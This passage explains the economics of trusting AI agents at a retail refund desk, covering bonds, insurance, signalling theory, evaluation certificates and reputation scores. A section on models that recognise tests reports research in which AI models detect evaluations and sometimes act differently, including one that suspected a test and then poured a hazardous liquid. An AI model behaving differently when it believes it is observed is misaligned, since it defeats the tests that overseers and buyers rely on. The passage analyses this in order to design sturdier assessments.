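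Insurers often make customers bear the first part of a loss so that they stay careful. That wouldn't work for this provider, because the reviews would pay for themselves only if its share of a leak were at least $1.44 million, and it doesn't have that much. Somebody therefore has to check the reviews. The insurer could do it and adjust the premium, or the retailer could combine the policy with the $12,000 bond.

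### Many failures at once

Insurance also depends on failures being independent. Suppose an insurer covers 200 retailers, each with a 0.5% chance of a $2 million leak in a given year. It expects one leak a year and collects $2 million in premiums. If the leaks are independent, the chance of more than five in one year is below 0.1%, so a $10 million reserve is almost always enough.

Now suppose all 200 retailers use AI agents built on the same model, and the only danger is a flaw that would expose all of them at once. Each retailer's chance of a loss is still 0.5%, and the average yearly loss is still $2 million. But the retailers now lose $400 million together about once in 200 years, and the reserve covers 2.5% of that. Real cases will fall somewhere in between, since retailers give their AI agents different permissions and data. GovAI warns that insurers could face losses of this kind because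 so many AI agents depend on a few developers' models. The risk is lower with human employees, who can make the same mistake but are not copies of one another.

The insurer could ask which model each customer uses and limit how many customers it covers on any one model. It could also buy its own insurance against a very bad year. Both would raise premiums or leave some retailers without cover.

### The cost to small providers

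Bonds favour companies with money to spare. If 50 retailers each ask the provider for a $12,000 bond, it has to lock up $600,000. A large company might manage this easily, but a start-up with a better product might not be able to raise the money. Hua, Peng and colleagues assumed in their simulation that 90% of providers would post a negligible amount of collateral and only 10% would post an amount equal to the whole transaction. Nobody has measured these rates for companies that sell AI agents, but it is plausible that most would post little collateral and few would post the full amount.

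Some of that burden is avoidable. If one monthly review protects all 50 retailers and skipping it saves $3,000 in total, a single $12,000 bond is enough to deter the provider. The retailers could share one bond and one auditor if they agreed in advance how to divide a forfeited bond. A new provider could also build up the bond by leaving part of each month's fee in escrow. At $1,000 a month, that would take a year, and until then the retailer would have to check the reviews more often or give the provider access to fewer customer records.

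## Reading and issuing evaluation certificates

A retailer choosing between two providers knows little about either provider's AI agent. A bond would help, but a new provider may not be able to post one, and checking the agent's decisions helps only after it has started work. The retailer could instead ask for an evaluation certificate, in which an identified assessor states that a named version of a system passed specified tests. How much the retailer should trust the certificate depends mostly on how hard it would be to get one for a poor system.

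### How poor products drive out good ones

The market in which only bad cars sell comes from Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). That market has just two kinds of car, good and bad. Akerlof also gave an example in which quality varies continuously and no cars sell at all.

Suppose owners value their cars at anything from zero to $20,000, with every value equally common. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, but buyers can't judge individual cars. If the price is $10,000, only owners who value their cars at $10,000 or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody pays $10,000. If the price falls to $7,500, the average car on offer is worth only about $5,600 to a buyer. Every other price is also more than the average car on offer is worth to a buyer, so no cars sell, even though every car is worth more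 to a buyer than to its owner.

Akerlof argued that dishonest sellers not only cheat buyers but also drive honest sellers out of business. He listed several institutions that limit the problem. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by avoiding the brand in future. Licences and diplomas certify skill, but only if people trust whoever issues them. He noted that able pupils at schools with a poor reputation gain little from their certificates.

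### Why a signal must cost a poor agent more

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) used a numerical example to work out how demanding a diploma has to be. Workers in one group each produce goods worth 1, and workers in the other each produce goods worth 2. Reaching education level y takes money and effort worth y for a less productive worker and y/2 for a more productive one.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers stay away if

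2 − y* < 1,

and the more productive ones get the education if

2 − y*/2 > 1.

Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. At 1.5, for example, a less productive worker would end up with 0.5 after paying for the education, and 1 without it. A more productive worker ends up with 1.25 after paying for it. The employer expects educated workers to be more productive, and its experience after hiring them confirms this.

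If education cost both groups the same, either everyone would get it or nobody would. Economists call the requirement the single-crossing condition, after a graph with education on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical axis. Each curve on the graph joins the combinations of education and pay that a worker considers equally good. Less productive workers need a bigger pay rise for each extra unit of education, so their curves are steeper, and each one crosses a more productive worker's curve only once.

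Signals can be wasteful. If 80% of the workers are the more productive kind and nobody gets an education, competing employers would pay everyone the average, 1.8, and both groups would be better off than at y* = 1.5. Spence also pointed out that a characteristic can be a signal for one job and not for another, because the people who can acquire it easily may not be the ones who are good at the second job. For example, a high score in programming could be a good signal for a coding agent but a poor one for a refund agent.

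### Signals and screens

A certificate can serve as a signal or a screen. In *Signalling*, Rasmusen (2005) says that an agent who chooses the signal before seeing a contract offer is signalling, and that one who chooses it afterwards is being screened.

A provider that gets a certificate and then looks for customers is sending a signal. If a retailer announces that it will hire only a provider whose AI agent passes the retailer's own test, it is screening. *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1990) shows that under certain conditions every outcome of screening is also a possible outcome of signalling. The difference still matters in practice because it usually determines who picks the test, and a provider will pick one that its product does well on.

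A missing certificate isn't proof of poor quality either. In *Signaling to Experts*, Kurlat and Scheuer (2020) extended Spence's model to employers who can partly judge workers themselves. In their model, some good workers skip the education that would signal their ability, and the better-informed employers hire them at a profit. A retailer that has old claims with known answers might similarly use them to find a good provider that has never paid for a certificate.

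### A test of 300 refund cases

Suppose an assessor tests an AI agent on 300 old refund claims for which employees have already established the right decision, and certifies the agent if it makes at most nine errors. An agent that gets 2% of decisions wrong makes six errors on average and passes about 92% of the time. One that gets 5% wrong makes 15 on average and passes about 7% of the time.

If the retailer initially thinks the two kinds of system are equally likely, a pass raises the chance that it has the better one to

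0.92 / (0.92 + 0.07) ≈ 93%.

The weaker system would cost the retailer an extra $18,000 a month in errors, so the certificate cuts the expected extra loss from $9,000 a month to about $1,300. The certificate would be less convincing if only one system in five on the market were the better kind. A pass would then raise the chance that the retailer had the better kind to a little under 80%.

The assessor can change the number of cases or the number of errors allowed:

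| Test | 2% system passes | 5% system passes | Chance that a certified system is the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 cases, at most 9 errors | 92% | 7% | 93% |
| 300 cases, at most 7 errors | 75% | 2% | 98% |
| 600 cases, at most 19 errors | 98% | 2% | 98% |

Allowing fewer errors makes a pass more convincing, but then a quarter of the better systems fail. A longer test avoids this but requires establishing 300 more answers.

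The test also meets Spence's condition, although both providers pay the same fee. Suppose each attempt costs $1,200 and uses new cases. A provider will pay for an attempt if the certificate is worth more to it than the fee divided by its chance of passing, which is about $1,300 for the better system and $17,000 for the weaker one. If a certificate brings in $10,000 of profit, only providers with the better system have a reason to take the test. If it brings in $50,000, providers with the weaker system will keep trying until they pass. A valuable certificate therefore needs a harder test or a limit on attempts.

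### Models that recognise tests

These figures assume that an AI agent has the same error rate in real use as in the test. If the weaker system recognises all 300 cases as a test and is careful enough to get only 2% of them wrong, it passes 92% of the time, as often as the better system. Getting a certificate then costs both providers the same, and a pass leaves the retailer with a 50% chance that the system is the better one. If the weaker system recognises 60% of the cases and is equally careful with those, its error rate in the test is 3.2%. It then passes about half the time, and a pass raises the chance that the system is the better one to only about 64%.

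Current models are quite good at telling tests from real use, at least when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

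Earlier measurements supported the same conclusion. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 on records of AI agents at work. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% over training.

These results show that models can tell tests from real use, but a certificate fails only if the model also acts on the difference. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, since a model that can tell the difference when asked may never consider it unprompted. Their real-use records came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's own traffic. The results also depend on which model produced those records, because every model they tested tended to see Claude's as more realistic than GPT's or Gemini's.

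*SayDo* (2026) tested models controlling simulated robots in hazardous situations. Where the reasoning was visible, models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of the single-turn cases and 6% of the longer ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of the cases of apparent suspicion, acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where it appeared to suspect a test and 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, a test that the model always recognised would understate its rate of unsafe conduct by more than a third.

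But the difference may have other causes. For example, the situations that looked most like tests may also have been the most obviously dangerous. *SayDo* reports no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one example, a model wrote that it was in a simulated test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, but then decided that the test probably called for pouring the liquid, and poured it.

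Experiments that change a model's internal signals give better evidence of a causal effect. Li and colleagues cite several in which researchers strengthened or removed the signals associated with recognising a test, and behaviour relevant to safety changed. Such experiments need access to the model's parameters, which neither the retailer nor most assessors have. They can instead make the test harder to recognise by using real claims with the spelling mistakes and missing details left in, connecting the agent to its usual tools, and mixing the test cases with live ones. The retailer can also compare the certified error rate with the errors it finds in live use.

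### Wrong answers and repeated attempts

The assessor's answer key can contain mistakes. Suppose six of its 300 answers are wrong. The better system answers nearly all six of these cases correctly, but the assessor marks those answers wrong, so the system can make only about three real errors and still pass. Its chance of passing falls from 92% to less than 20%. A system that learned the answer key during training would still pass easily.

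Both faults turned up in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which models fix bugs in real software and automatic checks judge the fixes. The Decoder reported that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions. The audited problems made up 27.6% of the test, so at least 16% of the whole test was faulty. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the test was no longer a good measure of coding ability. A buyer who had relied on small differences in scores could have chosen the worse model.

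Selective reporting makes a certificate weaker evidence of quality. If a provider takes the 300-case test ten times, with new cases each time, and shows the retailer only its best result, the weaker system has about an even chance of passing at least once, and the better system is almost certain to. A certificate then raises the probability that the provider has the better system to only about two-thirds.

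Something similar has happened on leaderboards, which rank models by their test results. One of them, Chatbot Arena, asks people which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor, and the site's operators disputed parts of the paper. Even so, choosing the best of many results would exaggerate a model's quality.

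An assessor can prevent this by registering each attempt before it starts and printing the number of attempts on the certificate. One assessor's count would miss any attempts the provider made with another, so assessors would have to share their registers.

### Who pays the assessor

If a provider chooses and pays its assessor, the assessor may lose a customer by failing the product. Even without asking for a false result, the provider can switch to a more lenient assessor the next year.

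Good evidence on auditing comes from outside AI. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report that a plant met the pollution standard when it didn't, and the plants they audited polluted less.

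The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI agent. Still, a group of retailers could copy most of the arrangement by paying into a fund, drawing an assessor's name at random, and having a second assessor repeat one test in ten.

An adviser's column in Observer makes the related point that an honest assessor is of limited use to a company that ignores the findings. Its example is the bank Barings, which collapsed in 1995 after one trader hid losses of about £827 million. The trader also ran the office that recorded his trades. An internal audit had pointed this out the year before, but the managers didn't deal with it promptly.

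### Reading a certificate

Suppose a provider shows the retailer a certificate for its refund agent. The assessor tested the agent on 20 January, and it made five errors in 300 cases. It is now May, and the retailer's log shows which product the retailer is actually running.

| Question | Invented certificate | What the retailer should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Which version? | 3.1 | It has used version 3.2 since 2 March, so the result is for an older product |
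| Which tools and permissions? | Could look up orders; couldn't pay; no second AI agent to summarise messages | The assessor didn't test the part that caused the lamp error, or any payments |
| How similar are the cases? | Typed claims about lost parcels | Useful for those, but not for handwritten receipts or false claims |
| Who chose and paid the assessor? | The provider did both | It should ask about other assessors and failed attempts |
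| When does it expire? | After 12 months | The date matters less than whether the product has changed |
| Which updates void it? | A new model | New instructions or tools can change decisions too, and the certificate ignores them |

This certificate is still useful to the retailer, because a provider whose January version did well is more likely to have a good version in May than one with no results. But the 93% figure no longer applies, and the retailer should check more decisions until it has tested the current version.

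If the provider still offers version 3.1, the retailer can do some of that cheaply by running both versions on 1,000 recent claims and having employees read only the cases where the decisions differ. If there are 40 such cases, the comparison costs $160 instead of $4,000. It shows whether the update made the decisions better or worse, but doesn't reveal errors that both versions make.

Most of the table's questions would be easier to answer if assessors recorded the same facts. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, calls for a signed record of the agent's identity, capability level and scores, the assessor's name, the date and the conditions for expiry, along with rules for renewing, suspending and revoking certificates. Assessors should also record the number of errors and attempts, since an agent could pass with no errors or with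 nine. They should count wrong payments and wrong refusals separately, because a system that approves every claim could pass a test containing few false claims.

### Certificates, audits and laws

AIUC-1, which some insurers rely on, is probably the best-known standard written specifically for AI agents. According to a column in Observer, companies including JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft contributed to it, and independent auditors verify that an agent meets it. Insurers want the standard to be demanding, which may partly offset the provider's interest in an easy one. The column gives no figures on whether certified agents fail less often.

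It also argues that large buyers should agree on common requirements, as far as competition law allows. These would include independent test results relevant to the intended use and access to evidence after an incident. The National Retail Federation is a member of PACT AI, a group that started in the summer of 2026 to promote independent verification. Such a group would be well suited to running a shared test for refund agents, because no single shop could afford to keep replacing the test cases. But its members have not yet shown that they will adopt common requirements.

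Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. These are useful but aren't strictly certificates, because the developer usually chooses the tests and reports on its own product. A card also covers the model, whereas the retailer buys an agent with its own tools and instructions. The admissions in a card are often the most credible parts. For example, OpenAI had little commercial reason to write that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor unless it was true.

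Governments have begun to take an interest in who does assessments. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Even if the companies keep to it, an audit of a developer's controls won't measure how often the retailer's refund agent is wrong.

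An early version of SB 813, a 2025 Californian bill, would have let a private body approved by the state certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. AB 1405, another Californian bill from that year, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. The legal defence in SB 813 would make a certificate much more valuable. By the arithmetic of the 300-case test, that would also give providers with weak products more reason to keep trying for one, so the scheme would need stricter tests and closer supervision of the assessors.

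The EU AI Act will require an assessment of high-risk systems before they go on sale, and a new one after a substantial modification. For most stand-alone uses, such as recruitment, the provider can do the assessment itself. The provider then risks a fine if its declaration is false, but a customer gets no independent opinion.

### Permissions that depend on a certificate

A certificate can determine what an AI agent is allowed to do, as well as whether a company buys it. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes three tests: whether the agent keeps to its instructions, whether it resists false information, and whether its behaviour holds up under pressure. The lowest score sets the agent's permissions, so an agent can't make up for ignoring instructions by resisting false information well.

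Suppose the refund agent scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If paying up to $100 requires 0.6 on every test and paying up to $500 requires 0.8, its limit is $100. The scores also lose value as they age:

current score = original score × e^(−λt),

where t is the time since the test and λ sets how fast the score falls. With λ at 0.02 a month, the 0.7 drops below 0.6 after nearly eight months, and the agent then loses its permission to pay until it passes again. Any change to the model's parameters voids the certificate immediately, and surprise tests can lower the limit at any time. If one agent passes work to another, both need the right certificate.

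This gives a deployer a sensible way to connect test results to its existing controls. But the rule on updates is too narrow for the refund desk because it ignores new instructions and tools. Surprise tests prevent a provider from preparing for a particular date, but they don't help if the model detects the test. Baxi proposes changing the questions regularly and using at least three different models as judges, but these measures address memorised answers more than test detection.

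The paper's theoretical claims are weaker than its design. One theorem holds that the system's average safety, weighted by the money each agent can put at risk, never falls as more agents join. But if an agent with a safety score of 0.6 and $1,000 at risk joins one with a score of 0.9 and the same amount at risk, the average drops from 0.9 to 0.75. Another result is that providers gain more from improving their test scores than from making their agents more capable. This assumes that capability never wins an agent more work at a given level of permission, which seems unlikely. Baxi hasn't tested the system, even in a simulation.

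In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) consider who should control an AI agent that works inside somebody's account on a platform. At the refund desk, a shopper might authorise her own agent to log in to her account and file a claim, and the retailer, which runs the platform, might want to block it. If the retailer can always block such agents, developers have less reason to build them, but if it never can, developers have too little reason to prevent harm to the retailer and its other customers.

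Under Zhang and Xu's "certified delegation", the retailer couldn't refuse a certified agent merely because it was software. The agent would have to act with the shopper's permission, do only what she could do herself, stop when she told it to, and keep records. The retailer could still block uncertified agents, or certified ones that broke these rules.

Zhang and Xu's model has a sorting result much like Spence's. If providers with lower compliance costs gain more from certification, only those above a certain level of efficiency get certified. If the standard is too strict, no provider gets certified and the platform is back in full control. In a simulation, the loss compared with an ideal arrangement was 19.5% when the platform had control, 17.5% when the user did, and 9.5% with certification. Zhang and Xu chose the inputs to show how the model works, so these figures aren't estimates for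 any real platform.

Certification schemes also allow for mistakes by the assessor. Providers need a right to appeal and retake the test, because a good agent that is wrongly failed is shut out. If an unsafe agent passes, the platform can't easily refuse it access, so somebody has to monitor certified agents and be able to suspend them. The platform shouldn't have sole control of the standard, since a retailer that wants fewer refund claims could make the test too expensive for any shopper's agent to pass.

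## Building a trust score from an agent's record

Monitoring a certified AI agent in real use produces a record of its decisions. A company can turn that record into a trust score, a number that helps it decide how far to rely on the agent. The retailer might raise the refund limit for an AI agent with a good score, or use scores to choose between providers.

A score can predict conduct as long as the software keeps behaving as it did before. It can also discipline a party that would lose business after a bad rating, but only if that party values its future. At the refund desk, that party is the provider, because there is little evidence that an AI agent works better for the sake of a later reward.

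### Predicting from a clean record

Suppose the retailer worries about a rare but serious failure, such as sending a refund to a stranger's bank account. Its payment software compares every payment with the account on the order, so it would detect any such failure at almost no cost, and so far it has found none. If each case has the same independent chance p of failing, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

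(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, the retailer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean cases, or three months of refund requests. A single failure among them would weaken the bound to about 1 in 6,300.

The rule assumes that the same system handled every case. If the provider replaces the model after two months, the first 20,000 cases belong to the old version. By the end of the third month, the new version has handled only 10,000 cases, which gives a bound of about 1 in 3,300. A provider that updates its model every month never gets a lower bound than that.

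How the retailer checks that the cases were clean also matters. If its software noticed only half of the misdirected payments, the bound from 30,000 cases would be 1 in 5,000. If only a person could recognise the failure, checking all 30,000 at $4 each would cost $120,000.

### How a good name deters cheating

In 1981, the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained how future sales can keep a firm honest when customers can't judge quality before they buy and no court enforces the firm's promises. Customers pay a reputable firm more than its costs, and the firm loses that extra profit if it cheats because they stop buying from it.

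Suppose a good name brings the refund desk's provider an extra $1,000 of profit a month, and the provider values a dollar next month at 98 cents today. The name is then worth

$1,000 × (0.98 + 0.98² + 0.98³ + …) = $1,000 × 0.98 / 0.02 = $49,000.

A provider that could gain $20,000 by cheating would lose more than twice as much if customers found out. But if they notice only 25% of the time, the expected loss is $12,250, so cheating is profitable.

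Klein and Leffler argued that when firms charge more than their costs, they compete by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising and shop signs, rather than by undercutting each other. This spending uses up the extra profit in advance, and customers can see from it that the firm has something to lose.

This reasoning can fail if everyone knows when the business will end. In the last month, the firm has no future sales to protect, so it cheats. Customers expect this and stay away, so the firm has nothing to protect in the month before either, and so on back to the first month. David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a little doubt about the firm's character can prevent this collapse.

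In their model, a chain store faces a possible competitor in one town after another. A price war costs an ordinary chain more than sharing the market, so it would never fight in the last town. But competitors think there is a small chance that the chain prefers to fight. An ordinary chain therefore fights in the early towns so that later competitors can't tell it from one that prefers to fight.

Suppose a competitor stays out if it thinks the chance of a price war is at least one half. With n towns left, competitors stay out as long as they think the chance that the chain is aggressive is above 0.5^n. Even a chance of 1 in 1,000 deters them until about the last ten towns.

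A dishonest provider could similarly behave like an honest one for years so that customers think it is honest. Its record would become a poor predictor of its conduct shortly before it planned to leave the market. If a provider announces that it will close its service in December, the retailer should check more decisions in the autumn, even if the provider's score is high.

### When a new name is cheap

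The $49,000 also assumes that a provider that cheats loses its good name for good. If it can open a new account and rebuild the same reputation in six months, it loses only

$1,000 × (0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98⁶) ≈ $5,600.

A $20,000 gain then easily outweighs the loss.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem in a 2001 paper on cheap pseudonyms. If people can change names freely, nobody can tell a real newcomer from a cheat who has come back. The usual defence is to distrust every newcomer until it has proved itself, which puts anyone who starts again at a disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick showed that no other arrangement does much better as long as names are free, so honest newcomers have to face distrust because of cheats.

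In the example, a new provider would have to wait about 26 months for a full reputation before a cheat had $20,000 to lose. An honest newcomer would lose the same $20,000 of profit during the wait. Customers could instead keep the wait at six months and charge an entry fee of about $14,400, but honest start-ups would pay that too. Friedman and Resnick also suggested a less wasteful solution: a trusted intermediary gives each person one name that can't be replaced, without revealing who is behind it.

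### A good reputation can also be tempting

A good reputation attracts business, which gives a dishonest provider more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem and applies the model mainly to AI agents that handle customers' money.

In the model, reputation consists of how good the agent's ratings are and how long a record supports them. Improving either brings more business. In each period, the agent (in practice, whoever controls the software) chooses to work honestly or steal. If it works honestly, it earns a fee on the money it handles and decides how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings. If it steals, it takes a share of the money, pays a fixed cost to start again, and continues with a worse reputation.

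When reputation changes very slowly, a simple comparison determines whether more business makes theft more or less tempting. In the paper's numerical example, the fee is 6% and a thief can take 70%. If the agent values the next period at 95% of the current one, the fees from a dollar of business in every period are worth

$0.06 / (1 − 0.95) = $1.20.

That is more than the 70 cents the agent could steal, so extra business gives it more reason to stay honest. If it values the next period at only 90%, the fees are worth 60 cents, and extra business makes theft more tempting. When Gatta and colleagues let reputation change faster, extra business could make theft more tempting at some levels of reputation and less tempting at others.

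A retailer that trusts its provider with more money as the provider's trust score improves may increase the temptation to take it. This is most likely if the provider needs cash soon or earns little compared with what it could take.

The model also compares two penalties for theft, lowering the agent's rating or taking away its name so that it starts again from almost nothing. Losing the name generally deters theft at more levels of reputation, because an agent that keeps its name keeps the benefit of its long record. In practice a thief would choose whichever penalty hurt less. A customer should therefore stop dealing with a provider after one proven theft, rather than average the theft with thousands of good ratings.

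A stake, which in the model is a bond that grows with the amount of business, makes theft less profitable, but an honest agent has to lock up the money too. If the stake is 30 cents for each dollar of business, and locking up a dollar costs the agent 5 cents a period, its profit on a dollar of business falls from 6 cents to 4.5. In the model, good work benefits the agent only by attracting more business later, so if that business earns a quarter less, the agent has less reason to spend money on quality.

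The best stake is therefore the smallest one that prevents theft. Paying interest on it would also help by lowering the cost to an honest agent. If locking up the money is expensive enough, a larger stake can make theft relatively more attractive to an agent with a lot of business. But in the case Gatta and colleagues could solve exactly, this never led an honest agent to steal.

The model uses no data from real markets, and the result about quality applies only to agents that are always honest. The model also assumes that theft always damages the agent's reputation and that ratings reflect the quality of the work. Evidence from an open register of AI agents gives little support to the second assumption.

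### Ratings on an open register

ERC-8004 is a standard for registers of AI agents on a blockchain. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or operator can rate it. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They also collected the files that describe the agents and the ratings, along with data on transaction fees and payments.

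| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered AI agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
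| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the 173,473 registrations were placeholders. Roughly 12,000 had a valid file that declared at least one service. The study's abstract calls these services "live", but the count includes any declared service, whether or not it worked. The same description of a trading agent appeared in more than 49,000 registrations.

Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found a similar pattern among the first 10,000 registrations there, all made in less than eight hours. They belonged to 394 wallets (blockchain accounts). Of the 2,144 registrations that linked to a description, only 72 led to a readable file. One address wrote 65.8% of the ratings.

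The ratings that Xiong and colleagues collected had several weaknesses. For example, reviewers used the same field for scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars, so an average of these numbers has no clear meaning.

The register's built-in average also gives no protection against extreme values. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. Limiting ratings to a maximum of 100 would help agents with long records, but not those with short ones. To raise the average of n ratings from m to a target t, a cheat needs about

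n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

perfect ratings. An agent with 500 ratings that average 80 would need another 500 to reach 90, but an agent with two ratings would need only two. In the study, the median agent needed one.

Faking that rating costs less than six cents on any of the three blockchains. Little money was usually at stake. The median agent with traceable payments on Base had received only 70 cents, though that is still 259 times the cost of a fake rating there.

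An owner can easily evade the rule against rating their own agent by using a new wallet. Computer scientists call identities that one person creates in bulk Sybils. To find them, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first money and flagged groups of wallets with a common source. They rightly call these groups only candidates for coordinated campaigns, since a shared source doesn't prove a shared owner. An exchange, for example, can send many unrelated customers their first money.

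But some of the groups behaved suspiciously. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common source wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a perfect score, and 79 of them then did nothing more.

Some of the flagged ratings were unfavorable. Among agents that still had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered scores on Ethereum by a median of 11 points but raised them on BNB Smart Chain by about 9. The study didn't establish whether anyone lost money by relying on the scores.

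Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard:

- The register should apply one test of whether an AI agent is active, and hide those that fail.
- Each type of rating should have a fixed unit and range.
- The default score should be a median or an average without the extremes, and should limit each reviewer's influence.
- Each rating should refer to a payment or task that the register can verify.
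- Influencing a score should cost more when more money depends on it, for example through a deposit that a dishonest reviewer would lose.
- Wallets with the same source of money should count as one reviewer, and an owner's related wallets shouldn't be able to rate its agents.

They have not tested these changes, and some would have side effects. Honest reviewers gain nothing from leaving a rating, so a deposit could drive them away before it deters a provider that profits from a high score. Cheats who know that the register groups wallets by their source of money can use several sources.

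Verifying payments is probably the most useful change, because an unverified claim of payment is very weak evidence that a rating is genuine. On Base, the study flagged 92.6% of the ratings that claimed a payment, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. But a provider can also make real payments to itself. If it pays its own AI agent $1 from a second wallet, it gets the dollar back and can attach the payment to a perfect rating.

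### Limiting what a buyer can lose

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) addresses this problem by limiting how much fake identities can take from honest buyers, instead of trying to detect the fakes. In its system, each participant extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to others. A buyer can pay a seller only through a chain of participants who trust one another, and only if every link has enough unused trust.

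Suppose only two links, each worth $10, lead from honest participants to a group of fraudsters. The fraudsters can create thousands of identities and extend $1,000 of trust to one another. But every payment from an honest buyer has to pass through one of the two links, so honest buyers can never have more than a total of $20 at risk with the group at one time.

Each payment reserves some of the trust along its path. If the buyer is satisfied, the reserved trust is released and the buyer gains a direct link to the seller worth the amount of the payment. If the buyer complains, the reserved trust is lost. A new seller can get its first link by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives. This fee is close to the one that would deter Friedman and Resnick's returning cheats, but it rises with the amount a newcomer can take.

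A malicious buyer could try to use up honest sellers' trust by complaining about good work. The system therefore limits path length and lets buyers gain links into the honest part of the network only by paying honest sellers. The damage from false complaints can't exceed a fixed multiple of what the malicious buyers have paid.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype with up to 10,000 fake identities, and the possible loss stayed within the limit. Approving a common payment cost about 4 to 21 cents. They ran the tests with past Ethereum transactions and artificial payments on a local test network, so it isn't clear how often real buyers would fail to find a path to a seller they wanted.

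The guarantee also depends on the honesty of the participants the system trusts from the start. A patient seller can still earn more trust through honest work and then cheat buyers of the whole amount, as Kreps and Wilson's model would predict. As with escrow, the limit covers only the payment to the seller, not the damage from bad work.

### Building a score for the refund desk

The retailer can build a more reliable score than an open register can, because it holds the audit trail. Each entry should refer to a real decision whose outcome someone has verified, and the random checks are the best source of such entries.

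The score should account for difficulty. Suppose the retailer is comparing two providers, and 5% of its own claims are hard, with missing documents or contradictory evidence.

| | Errors on easy claims | Errors on hard claims | Hard claims in its record | Error rate in its record | Error rate on the retailer's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 1% | 20% | 5% | about 2% | about 2% |
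| Provider B | 1.2% | 30% | 1% | 1.5% | 2.6% |

Provider B does worse on both kinds of claim but has the better overall record because it has handled fewer hard ones. If customers chose providers by their overall records, B would gain by refusing hard claims. The retailer can avoid this by calculating a separate error rate for each kind of claim and weighting the rates by its own mix of claims. It should also weight errors by what they cost, so that wrongly paying a $600 claim counts as much as wrongly paying ten $60 claims.

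A short record deserves less trust than a long one. A new AI agent that has made 50 decisions without an error could still have a true error rate of almost 6%, while an agent with 200 errors in 10,000 checked decisions probably has a rate below 2.3%. Ranking agents by the highest error rate consistent with their records would put the experienced agent first. This puts new providers at a disadvantage, which they could reduce by offering to work on a few hundred old claims with known answers.

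If several retailers share their scores, they need to limit each company's influence. Otherwise a shell company owned by the provider could submit 1,000 perfect ratings and outweigh 20 real customers. Retailers can also check one another's ratings against invoices, which is harder if the register is anonymous.

### What to keep after an update

When the provider changes the software, the old record is still useful but should carry less weight. Suppose the retailer has 30,000 clean cases from the old version and counts each as a tenth of a case for the new one. That gives 3,000 cases, which raises the bound from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The new version would have to handle 27,000 clean cases to restore the earlier bound.

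The one-tenth weight is a judgement and should depend on what changed. Correcting a spelling in the instructions might justify keeping nearly all of the record, while switching to a new model might justify keeping very little. Comparing the two versions on old claims can help set the weight, but even complete agreement on 1,000 claims is weak evidence against a failure that happens once in 10,000.

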